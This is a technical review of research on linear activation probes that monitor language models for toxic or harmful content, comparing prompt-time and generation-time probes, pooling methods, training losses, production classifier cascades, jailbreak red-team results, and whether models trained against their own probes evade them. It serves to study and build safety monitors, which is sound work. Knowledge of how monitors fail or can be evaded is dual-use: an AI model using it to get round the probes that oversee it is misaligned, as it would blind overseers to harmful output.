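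The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues report accuracy at the best threshold, *ForeSight* discards responses on which the judges disagreed, and a baseline in a paper that promotes another method may not be well tuned. Even so, the gap suggests that the first token's logits predict the toxicity of the prompt much better than that of the finished response.

### Harmful intent before decoding

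More recent studies use activations and report even higher scores. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports AUROCs above 0.9 for linear probes on the hidden state at the final prompt token, across five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper says the probe outputs the probability that the prompt will elicit a harmful response, but according to its appendix, the labels indicate whether the instruction was harmful. The harmful examples are dangerous requests, and the benign ones are everyday instructions and school-style math problems. A probe could tell these apart by topic alone, perhaps even by keywords, and probes on early layers already reach about 0.9.

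The same paper reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the probe's scores and human ratings of responses. However, it describes taking the activations for this comparison from generated text, so the result can't count as prediction from the prompt alone.

The 99 percent figure is the best result, not the average, from *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a paper by Liu, He and colleagues for the USENIX Security conference of 2026. They trained a small two-layer neural network at every layer of the language model, again on the last prompt token, to separate harmful from benign prompts. The label is again the type of prompt. In an illustration of the method, the harmful prompt asks how to manufacture illegal drugs and the benign one asks how to grill a salmon fillet. Liu and colleagues call their classifiers "toxicity probes", although the drug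 question is harmful without being rude.

Liu and colleagues report their probes' accuracy without claiming that the model uses the features the probes detect. They combined several layers into one detector, which missed half as many harmful prompts as the simplest alternative, which was to count a harmful prompt as detected if the model refused it. So the activations often revealed a harmful request that the model still answered. They call this a "recognition–enforcement gap". *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains a similar classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, also with labels for the prompt.

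### Recognising a prompt and predicting the reply

For toxicity, the gap can be in the opposite direction, because a model can detect that a prompt is hostile and still reply politely. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts are hostile, and that the model gives rude replies to 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. That makes 28 rude replies, 20 of them to hostile prompts. A probe that detects hostile prompts perfectly has an AUROC of 1 on prompt labels, but an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting rude replies. Of the 200 prompts it flags, 180 get polite replies.

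The error in predicting harmful responses from the prompt alone depends on the model. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, a Llama 3.1 8B model complied with one of 300 harmful instructions (0.33 percent). After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with 97 percent of the same instructions. A perfect recogniser of harmful prompts would flag all 300 both times, correctly predicting a harmful response to only one of them before the fine-tuning but to 97 percent after it.

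Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, looked for the same gap in individual prompts. They work on models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to detect harmful intent from the state at the final prompt token. The probe at layer 16 of 32 had an AUROC of 0.946. When they ran 200 harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 62 that the layer 20 probe had already classed as harmful.

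The next experiment skipped or restored a single later layer while the model processed the prompt. When asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused with layer 21 in use but wrote the report with layer 21 skipped. The probe's score at layer 16 was the same in both runs because layer 16 comes before layer 21. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, restoring a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one, and another 170 refusals did not change.

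The figure of 62 in 200 probably overstates the problem for ordinary chatbots, because skipping layers damages a model's safety training. FlexiDepth, one of the layer-skipping models Li and Harris tested, gave harmful answers to 42 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8 percent for the model it was built from. The finding also applies only to a probe for intent. A probe trained on responses might have separated the 62 prompts from those the model refused, perhaps by reading a later layer. The experiment shows that a model can recognise harmful intent and still give a harmful response, but it doesn't establish how well the prompt's activations could predict that response.

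Earlier work suggested the same. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examines whether a model's internal states as it processes the prompt are similar for harmful instructions it accepts and those it refuses. Li and Harris cite it among studies showing that harmful content can remain recognisable in a model's internal states when the model fails to refuse.

### Toxicity across repeated samples

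The studies so far mostly concern harmful requests. For toxicity, the evidence that prompts and responses differ comes from text scores. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) compares the toxicity scores of prompts and responses and concludes that a prompt's score may be an unreliable indicator of the response's toxicity. Creative writing tasks were up to twice as likely as other tasks to produce a toxic response. Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including one trained only on Wikipedia. Given a non-toxic prompt, GPT-2 had a roughly even chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, which was typical of the five models. Even a perfect detector of toxic prompts would have missed these cases because the prompts were not toxic.

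Testing prompt-time prediction directly requires sampling many responses to each prompt to estimate its toxicity rate. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) does this with two families of open models, LLaMA and OLMo. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each prompt and counted how many a classifier labelled toxic. They then masked words in the prompt and sampled again to find words whose removal moved the count across a threshold of 5 in 100. Toxic responses were rare, but the researchers found such words, so a prompt's wording affects the risk.

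Even with 100 samples, estimates of such low rates are imprecise. If a prompt's true risk is 5 percent, the number of toxic responses will usually be between 1 and 9, so some prompts will cross the threshold by chance.

That study uses the words of the prompt rather than activations. No published study seems to have trained a probe on prompt activations to predict a toxicity rate measured this way. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt, but they counted refusals. Waldis and colleagues trained probes on prompt activations to predict the toxicity of the output, but they did not use a rate over many samples per prompt. Such an experiment would show how close a probe comes to the upper limit on prediction set by the variation among responses. Nearly all of the compute would go to sampling, since a single pass over each prompt supplies the activations.

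## How a generation-time probe is built

To train a probe on responses, a researcher first has the model generate them. For a toxicity probe, Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, respond to 500 toxic online comments. They then trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's 34 layers, using each response's averaged activations and Detoxify label. The layer 20 probe ranked the validation data best, so they used it and chose a threshold for it. The choice made at each step limits what the finished probe can do.

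### Prompts, responses and activations

The prompts have to produce enough toxic responses to train the probe. Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma without alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to behave acceptably, because the aligned version was hardly ever toxic. Even so, only 23 percent of the model's responses to a separate set of toxic comments were toxic. At that rate, 500 prompts yield about 115 toxic examples. Building a probe for a polite chatbot takes many more prompts or more provocative ones, which may not resemble those of ordinary users.

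Wehner and Fritz used greedy decoding, which gives only one response per prompt. Activations during the response also depend on the prompt, so the probe might succeed just by recognising provocative comments. Researchers can check this by sampling several responses per prompt, if some prompts lead to both toxic and non-toxic responses.

Filtering can undo that advantage. For *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) sampled five answers to each of several thousand factual questions from a version of GPT-4o, but kept only the questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. In a toxicity study, the same filter would remove the prompts that produced both toxic and non-toxic responses, which are the ones that could show whether a probe tracks the response rather than the prompt. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes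 the opposite approach, pairing unsafe prompts with both harmful responses and refusals so that the prompt alone doesn't determine the label. Some training sets also include responses from other models, which may not resemble the probed model's own.

The researcher can save the activations while the model writes, or recover them later by feeding the text back through the model (forced decoding). Forced decoding needs only the stored text, so it's easy to repeat for another layer, but the tokens, formatting markers and developer instructions must match the original run. Rounding differences between the two methods seem harmless. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) found that fast scoring of complete texts agreed with token-by-token scoring on a small Qwen model.

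Storing activations can be a problem. At two bytes per number, a model with 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers at every position produces about 59 megabytes of activations for a 500-token response, or about 6 terabytes for 100,000 responses. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) recommend recomputing activations during training, because this was far faster than moving saved ones in and out of storage.

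### Labels and the split

With Wehner and Fritz's cut-off of 0.5, a response that scores 0.49 gets the same label as one that scores 0.02. A probe can also learn from the score itself, since cross-entropy works with targets between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried both kinds of label for harmful content and found similar performance.

The researcher then splits the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all responses to the same prompt in one set. Otherwise, if a prompt leads to toxic responses 80 percent of the time, the probe can learn to recognise that prompt in training and use this to predict the labels of its responses in the test set. Tillman and Mossing split their data by question for this reason. Zibakhsh and colleagues also removed every training prompt that appeared in one of their test sets. If there is only one greedy response per prompt, an ordinary random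 split also keeps each prompt in one set, unless the data contains duplicate prompts.

### From many activations to one score

A response of n tokens has n activations in each layer but only one label. Pooling combines them. These are the common ways to get a single score s from a linear probe:

- Mean: s = (1/n) Σ (w · hₜ) + b
- Last token: s = w · hₙ + b
- Maximum: s = maxₜ (w · hₜ) + b
- Attention: s = Σ αₜ (v · hₜ) + b, with αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

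In attention pooling, training sets both v, which scores each token, and q, which determines how much weight the token gets.

The mean can dilute a short insult, since each token in a 64-token response has only 1/64 of the weight. The last token may reflect a polite closing sentence more than the insult before it. The maximum catches a single bad token anywhere, but longer responses have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token of a harmless response had an independent 0.1 percent chance of crossing the threshold, a 500-token response would have a 39 percent chance of crossing it at least once. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring scores are not independent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes false alarms triggered by isolated keywords to the use of the maximum. Requiring several stretches of text to support the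 verdict raised the detection rate by 35.55 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Taking the maximum of the activations, unlike taking the maximum of the scores, can produce a vector that the model never computed. It picks the largest value in each dimension separately, so it can combine a value from token 3 with another from token 40. Tillman and Mossing found that this made their probes worse. Averaging normalised activations also did much worse than using the last token alone, on passages that often ran to hundreds of tokens.

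Attention pooling can find the relevant tokens, but it has trouble with long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On long prompts, attention pooling raised too many false alarms. They got better results by replacing the weighted average with a maximum, or by taking the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens. They tested only prompts, but long responses could cause the same problem.

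A mean over the finished response cannot serve as an early warning, because it doesn't exist until the response has ended. In the library reply it includes h₆ and h₇, from after the insult, so a high AUROC would show only that the activations register toxicity. Software can update a running mean at every token:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (hₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t

A probe trained on means over whole responses has no partial means in its training data, and its test results do not apply to them. To find out whether the running mean at h₅ predicts the insult, a researcher has to test the probe at h₅.

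### Which layers, and what threshold

The best single layer is usually past the middle of the model. One example is layer 20 of 34, which is 59 percent of the way up, and Tillman and Mossing found the best results at about 75 percent. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids inflating the test score, since the layer that scores best on the test set may do so partly by chance.

A probe can use several layers by joining their vectors end to end. Cunningham and colleagues did this with every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and consistently got worse results with fewer layers. Using every layer adds little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

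Other detectors gained less from extra layers. SingProbe's AUROC for response safety was 0.965 with the final layer alone and 0.968 with three layers. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that selects layers anew at each token. Its F1 score rose from 91.9 with one layer to 93.6 with four, then fell slightly with more.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train a probe to select both the tokens and the layers it uses. The probe pools the tokens within each layer of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then pools the resulting vectors across layers. On ToxicChat, the F1 score was 73.5 with fixed pooling, 80.5 with learned attention weights and 84.5 with a larger attention network. When the probes were trained on a different dataset, these scores fell to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9, respectively. They attribute the gains mainly to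 selecting the right tokens and layers, but the largest probe has about 35 million parameters and the smallest about 3,000, so the larger probe's greater capacity may also have helped. As in the earlier experiments on ToxicChat, the labels describe prompts, not responses.

The threshold needs held-out data too. Wehner and Fritz chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on 50 samples, of which perhaps a dozen were toxic. Each sample changes that accuracy by two percentage points, and a probe that never raised an alarm would be right about 77 percent of the time. Zibakhsh and colleagues instead set thresholds at which no more than 5 percent, or 1 percent, of 1,703 safe responses triggered an alarm. For a monitor that runs during generation, false alarms should be counted per response rather than per token, because a single one is enough to stop a good answer.

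### One label for many tokens

Such a monitor needs a score at every token, but the toxicity scorer gives only one label for the whole response. In the library reply, the label "toxic" covers seven tokens, and the first five are harmless. Training only on the last token avoids labelling those five as toxic. But Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kelp* that this trains the probe to be accurate only at the end of the response, which encourages late alarms.

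Researchers can get finer labels by marking where the toxicity begins or by sampling rollouts from each prefix, but this takes considerably more annotation or compute. The three training losses compared here require only a label for the whole response. Their published results are for harmful content, not toxicity.

Let zₜ be the probe's score at token t, pₜ = σ(zₜ) the corresponding probability and ℓₜ the cross-entropy penalty for pₜ, given the response's label. The simplest remedy gives every token the response's label and averages the penalties:

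L = (1/n) Σ ℓₜ

Cunningham and colleagues change this in two ways. They smooth the scores by averaging each one with those just before it, over a window of M tokens. They then weight the penalties by a softmax, a formula that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/M, with m = M

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

L = Σ wₜ ℓ̄ₜ

Here ℓ̄ₜ is the penalty for the smoothed score. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues used M = 16 and τ = 1. During generation they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

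The weights depend on the probe's own scores, and at the start of training those scores are close to arbitrary. SingProbe's developers, at Ant Group, worried that a harmless token with a high initial score would attract most of the weight. Their loss therefore includes a factor β that measures how much the probabilities differ:

β = min(1, spread/κ)

aₜ = exp(β pₜ/θ) / Σₛ exp(β pₛ/θ)

L = Σ aₜ ℓₜ

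The spread is the standard deviation of the probabilities across the training batch, while κ and θ are fixed settings. If the probabilities are nearly equal, β is close to 0 and every token gets a weight of about 1/n, as in the simple average. As the spread grows, β rises to 1 and high-scoring tokens gain weight.

### A five-token example

Suppose the response "It is closed, idiot" has five tokens and is labeled "toxic". The scores below are invented. The example sets M = 1 (no smoothing), τ = 1, θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.3, and treats this response as the whole batch.

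| Token | Score | Probability | Uniform weight | Softmax weight | SingProbe weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −3 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| is | −2 | 0.12 | 20% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| closed | −2 | 0.12 | 20% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| , | −1 | 0.27 | 20% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| idiot | 2 | 0.88 | 20% | 91.5% | 90.3% |

With uniform weights, the loss is 1.75, and the four harmless tokens contribute 1.72 of it. Training would therefore raise their scores, even though low scores are correct before anything toxic has appeared. These tokens contribute only 0.15 with the softmax weights and 0.18 with SingProbe's.

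Now suppose the last word is "sorry", the label is "non-toxic" and the probe gives the same scores. The false alarm on the last word makes up most of both weighted losses, which are about 2.0 and 1.9, compared with 0.55 for the uniform loss. Weighting therefore penalises a confident false alarm more heavily, and low scores early in a toxic response less.

SingProbe's fallback matters early in training. If the five scores are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an accidental peak at "is", the softmax puts 40 percent of the weight on that word. SingProbe's β is then about 0.31, which lowers the word's weight to 26 percent, close to the 20 percent it would get under uniform weighting.

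With the actual window of 16 tokens, the probe would miss the insult. When a response is shorter than the window, Cunningham and colleagues average all its scores, which here gives −1.2, or a probability of 0.23. A long window suits instructions for making a weapon, which may continue for paragraphs. A toxicity probe would probably need a shorter one, since a single word can make a reply toxic.

### Detecting harm or predicting it

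Cunningham and colleagues justify their weights with two responses that share a harmless opening, one of which later becomes harmful. The uniform loss pushes the probability for the opening toward 0.5, which they consider a mistake because the opening is harmless. But 0.5 is the correct forecast if half of the continuations turn harmful. With representative data, uniform weights therefore suit a probe meant to estimate future risk, while the weighted losses favour detecting harm once it appears.

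Other methods make different assumptions about the hidden course of the risk. Kelp's loss treats the first 10 tokens of every response as benign and gives the last 10 the response's label. It also penalises needless changes in between. That would mislabel a reply that opens with an insult. *TRACE* (2026) gives each token its own small risk qₜ and accumulates these into a total that can only rise:

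Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

Its training compares only the final total with the response's label. According to the paper, the token at which Rₜ crosses a threshold is not necessarily where the harm begins.

Wei and colleagues tested a probe trained on copied labels, flagging a response as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The probe produced 137 false alarms and 10 misses. Their alternative gradually replaces the copied labels with targets based on where the probe's scores rose in the previous round of training. It reduced false alarms to 38 but increased misses to 31, and the F1 score rose from 87.7 to 93.6. Both probes used the same 0.5 threshold, so raising it for the first probe might have achieved part of this improvement.

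### The losses compared on one model

The SingProbe paper compares four losses using the same training data, base model (Ling-3.0-flash) and probe design (a small attention network on three layers). Its results for the two rival methods come from its own reproductions. The response AUROC uses the highest token score in each response. The token AUROC compares every token's score with a label that is 0 until the unsafe part begins. Both are averages over three test sets.

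| Training loss | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Concentrating the loss on high-scoring tokens clearly helps on this task. The Constitutional Classifiers++ and SingProbe losses differ by only 0.0003 in token AUROC, and SingProbe's does slightly worse on two of the three test sets. Its protection against early noise may make training safer, but there is little evidence here that it produces a better final probe. Kelp's loss is the best at ranking whole responses but the worst at locating the harm.

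The token AUROC also favours detection over forecasting. Giving a safe opening a high score because harm is likely to follow lowers a probe's token AUROC, even if the harm does follow. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which loss produces the best early warning.

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested SingProbe independently, using the released version for the small Qwen model. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5 percent of safe responses, it detected 71.8 percent of unsafe responses. A separate guard model the same size as the Qwen model detected 84.7 percent, but it increased the time per token by more than 80 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the probe.

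### Constitutional Classifiers++ in use

Cunningham and colleagues tested their design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measured how often attacks still succeeded. Smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded.

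They also tried using the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This matches a monitor that stops at the first alarm, but only the highest-scoring token then affects training, which can make learning difficult. The smoothed softmax loss did better than both this method and a version that introduced the maximum gradually.

The best probe outperformed the smaller of two separate classifiers built from language models and almost matched the larger, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The errors of the probe and the larger classifier overlapped less than those of the two classifiers, so averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's gave better results than using either alone.

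In the production system, a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. The system needed about one-fortieth as much computation as running a large classifier on every exchange.

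Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the probe and classifier working together. In about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness, and no single technique extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results cover weapons-related content and do not measure how well the probe alone would detect an insult.

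## Toxicity studies that compare prompt and response activations

Most of the generation-time probes described so far detect harmful content rather than toxicity specifically. Waldis and colleagues made the fullest comparison of prompt and response activations for toxicity, with more than 100,000 probing runs on over 20 models. Wehner and Fritz used only response activations, but they then trained a language model against its own toxicity probe.

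### Four pairings of activations and scores

Waldis and colleagues reduced RealToxicityPrompts to 22,000 prompts, shrinking it step by step while the scores for every attribute stayed statistically indistinguishable from those of the full dataset. They sampled the usual 25 responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0, drawing each token from the most likely ones that together make up 90 percent of the probability.

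At every layer, they averaged the activations over all prompt tokens to get one vector, and over all response tokens to get another. A linear probe then predicted a toxicity score from one of the two vectors. They repeated this over four data splits and five random seeds, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The table gives the correlation at the best layer, averaged over six Perspective attributes and six pre-trained models. Its last column gives the squared correlation, which is roughly the share of variance explained.

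| Activations | Score to predict | Peak correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 | 69% |
| Response | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 | 53% |
| Response | Toxicity of the response | 0.72 | 52% |
| Prompt | Highest toxicity in 25 responses | 0.67 | 45% |

Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores did far worse, so the probes trained on the real scores were not just fitting noise. They may still have relied mainly on individual words. The correlations peak in the first third of the layers and then decline, whereas most detectors in the previous section worked best in layers past the middle. The correlations are also higher for general toxicity, which a single word can trigger, than for threats, which depend more on context. An average of early-layer activations is close to a summary of which words occur in a text. A linear classifier trained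 on word counts would show how much of each correlation word occurrence can explain.

### The gap between 0.72 and 0.67

The probe on response activations (0.72) predicts the toxicity of a single response, while the probe on prompt activations (0.67) predicts the highest toxicity among 25 responses. The difference between the two results may therefore not be due only to waiting for the response.

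Those targets can differ widely. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, the prompt that most often drew a toxic response from LLaMA did so in 27 of 100 runs, and in 3 of 100 runs with OLMo. At these rates, a set of 25 responses would almost always include a toxic one for LLaMA, and would include one 53 percent of the time for OLMo. Yet 73 percent of LLaMA's responses to this prompt and 97 percent of OLMo's were not toxic.

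The highest correlation that any prompt-time probe could reach also depends on the target. For the three prompts in the earlier example, with risks of 5, 30 and 80 percent, the limit was 0.64 for predicting whether a single response is toxic. It falls to 0.45 for predicting whether at least one of 25 responses is toxic, because the second and third prompts almost always produce one. For prompts with risks of 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, the same change of target raises the limit from 0.36 to 0.85. Waldis and colleagues predict continuous scores rather than yes-or-no labels, but the limit still depends on the target and the prompts, so a correlation of 0.67 could be close to the limit or well short of it.

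Even with matching targets, the response probe would have an advantage because it averages activations over the finished text. The 0.72 therefore measures how well activations reflect toxicity already in the text. That is modest for this task, since Perspective computes its toxicity score from the text alone and a good enough text classifier could reproduce that score almost exactly.

A probe that scores each token separately can assess a response before it is complete. Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, trained such probes for output safety and found that a single middle layer was enough to reproduce most of a strong guard model's decisions. They also use the scores to halt or change unsafe responses partway through. A system that stops a response just after its first unsafe sentence saves the remaining computation, but it has detected the unsafe content rather than predicted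 it.

Averaging may also have weakened the prompt probe. Waldis and colleagues averaged activations over all prompt positions, but only the last one, h₀, reflects the whole prompt. In a typical 12-token prompt, h₀ gets one-twelfth of the weight. A probe on h₀ alone might have done better than 0.67.

The published paper also doesn't specify which of the 25 responses supplies the response label or the activations. It describes the label only as the toxicity of the output. If the label came from the most toxic response, the two probes had the same target after all. If it came from one response picked at random, it contains sampling noise that no prompt-time probe could predict. If the researchers averaged over all 25, most of that noise would cancel out.

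When Waldis and colleagues tried four wordings of the instruction to continue a text, the correlation between response activations and response toxicity varied by about 0.02, which is less than the gap of 0.05. To isolate what generation adds, a study would have to predict the same scores for the same responses separately from h₀ and from each later position.

### The prompt's toxicity in the response's activations

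Activations from the response predict the toxicity of the prompt (0.73) as well as they predict the toxicity of the response. A probe trained on response activations could therefore get some of its accuracy by detecting a toxic prompt.

Information about the prompt can reach the response's activations through the response's own words or through attention, which lets each position take in information from earlier positions. Waldis and colleagues found evidence that attention plays a role. The correlation between response activations and prompt toxicity took six layers to exceed 0.60, and they attribute this delay to attention transferring information gradually. If the response's words were the only source, one would expect the information to be available almost from the first layer.

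The other route is the wording of the response, since a model often continues in the tone of its prompt. The correlation between a prompt's toxicity and the highest toxicity in its 25 responses was 0.27 among toxic prompts and 0.40 among non-toxic prompts. For the original human continuations, the correlations were about −0.03 and 0.08, respectively.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that language models replicate and amplify toxicity more than human writers do. On toxic prompts, the models' toxicity scores averaged 0.61, compared with 0.34 for the human text. But each model score is the highest of 25 attempts, while each prompt has only one human continuation, so some of the difference would appear even if the models wrote exactly like people. On non-toxic prompts, the models scored slightly below the human text even by this measure, at 0.25 against 0.28. The human texts are also an unusual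 sample, because Gehman and colleagues selected the sentences by their toxicity. A fairer comparison would use one random model response and one human continuation per prompt, from sentences not selected for toxicity.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), a qualitative analysis of toxic outputs, also found that the type of toxicity in the prompt, such as profanity or sexual content, often carried over into the response. It classed every output as dependent on its prompt. Because the analysis covers only toxic outputs, it can't show how often a toxic prompt gets a non-toxic response.

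Prompt toxicity probably doesn't account for all of the 0.72. A probe that measured only the prompt's toxicity, even perfectly, could do no better than the correlation between prompt and response toxicity. That correlation is fairly low within each group of prompts, at least when the highest of the 25 scores represents the response. It must be higher over the whole dataset, because toxic prompts as a group lead to more toxic responses. The published averages don't show how much higher, so the share of the 0.72 that comes from the prompt is also unclear.

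The *SingProbe Technical Report* contains a second sign that response activations retain information about the prompt, this time for harmful content. SingProbe has separate outputs for the intent of the user's query and the safety of the response. The report tests the intent output by having the model write up to 512 tokens and averaging the intent scores over the response positions alone. The average F1 score on six benchmarks was 0.867, compared with 0.871 for the best separate guard model and 0.868 for GPT-5.1.

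This test doesn't distinguish the two routes either. A refusal often names what it refuses, so someone who saw only the response could often guess the query. But the problem for anyone building a response probe is the same whichever route the information takes, and comparing responses to the same prompt removes it.

### Pre-trained and instruction-tuned models

A pre-trained model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests, as a chatbot does. Waldis and colleagues compared both versions of six models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. (The pre-trained averages differ slightly from those above, which come from a separate summary in the paper.)

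| Measure | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity in 25 responses, toxic prompts | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Highest toxicity in 25 responses, non-toxic prompts | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with prompt toxicity, toxic prompts | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correlation with prompt toxicity, non-toxic prompts | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The pre-trained models all had toxicity scores between 0.58 and 0.63 on toxic prompts. The tuned models ranged from 0.21 for Llama 2 Chat to 0.42 for OLMo-Instruct. Stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant" explain a little of the improvement, since toxicity rose slightly when the researchers left out responses likely to contain them.

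Tuning also changed the activations, mainly in the upper layers. After tuning, probes predicted the prompt's toxicity better and the response's toxicity worse. Confusing the two is therefore a more serious problem for a chatbot, because its response activations hold more information about the prompt's toxicity, but among toxic prompts that information now barely predicts the response's toxicity (a correlation of 0.11).

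The drop for response toxicity may have a statistical explanation. A tuned model's responses are rarely toxic, so their scores vary less, and prediction errors of the same size produce a lower correlation. Suppose a well-fitted probe has a typical error of 0.15. The correlation is 0.80 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.55 if the standard deviation is 0.18, although the probe is just as accurate in absolute terms. The rise for prompt toxicity needs a different explanation, because both versions received the same prompts.

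Waldis and colleagues also compared the models and found that response activations predicted the prompt's toxicity better in less toxic models. On toxic prompts, the correlation between a model's toxicity and how well its activations predicted the prompt's toxicity reached −0.89. They infer that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model avoid toxic replies, and they followed this up by skipping individual layers. The correlation itself is weak support because it comes from six pre-trained and six tuned models, and the two groups differ on both measures. It may reflect little more than the difference between the groups.

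Last, Waldis and colleagues compared the original models with versions that other researchers had detoxified using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They report that on toxic prompts, DPO lowered the highest toxicity in 25 responses from 0.63 to 0.33 for Llama 2 and from 0.63 to 0.29 for Llama 3. All four kinds of probe did worse on the detoxified models at every layer, and so did probes for the number of words in the prompt, which has nothing to do with toxicity. The prompts had not changed, so a narrower range of scores can't explain why the probes for prompt toxicity and prompt length did worse. DPO seems to have altered the activations quite broadly, and a toxicity probe may not work well after it.

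### Training a model against its own probe

Wehner and Fritz trained the probes described in the previous section on response activations from Gemma-3-1B. Every prompt contained a toxic comment, so a probe could not succeed just by distinguishing hostile comments from friendly ones, though it could still use differences among the hostile ones. They averaged the activations over the finished response and trained no probe on prompt activations for comparison. Their AUROCs therefore measure how well a probe can detect toxicity from the activations of a complete response, but not how much those activations improve prediction over the prompt alone.

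For DPO, they sampled five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used the response with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred one and the response with the highest as the rejected one. They ran three versions, with scores from Detoxify (the text classifier that had labelled the probes' training data), a single probe, or the average of ten probes.

A second method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments. A penalty equal to the probe's estimated probability of toxicity was meant to keep the model from becoming toxic itself:

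L = L_text + λ · p_probe

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the text, and the main experiments used λ = 1. With ten probes, the penalty came from one probe at a time, in rotation.

They then measured the share of toxic responses to 100 new comments and the AUROC of two more sets of probes. They fitted the held-out probes before training the model but did not use them in the training. They fitted the retrained probes on the trained model's activations.

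| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

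Before training, 22 or 23 percent of the responses were toxic. All three versions of DPO lowered this share, and the text classifier lowered it most. Measured by AUROC, toxicity remained easy to detect after training with probes but became harder to detect after training with the text classifier. This is surprising, because one might expect a model trained against a probe to learn to evade it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe uses to tell the two responses apart. The drop in detectability after training with the text classifier fits what Waldis and colleagues found in detoxified models.

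The drop in toxicity after DPO also suggests that the probe detected differences between responses, and not only how hostile the prompt was. The probe chose between five responses to the same comment. If it had detected only the comment's hostility, its choices would have been unrelated to the toxicity of the responses, and training on them should not have reduced toxicity. A control run with randomly chosen pairs would have made this more convincing.

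More data would also be needed. All the results come from a single random seed, and Wehner and Fritz call them noisy. The fall from 23 to 14 toxic responses in 100 is less than two standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent. The text classifier's advantage over the single probe is three responses. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 comments, the 0.866 is based on only 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between 0.770 and 0.992 is harder to attribute to sampling chance, but another training run might have produced a smaller one.

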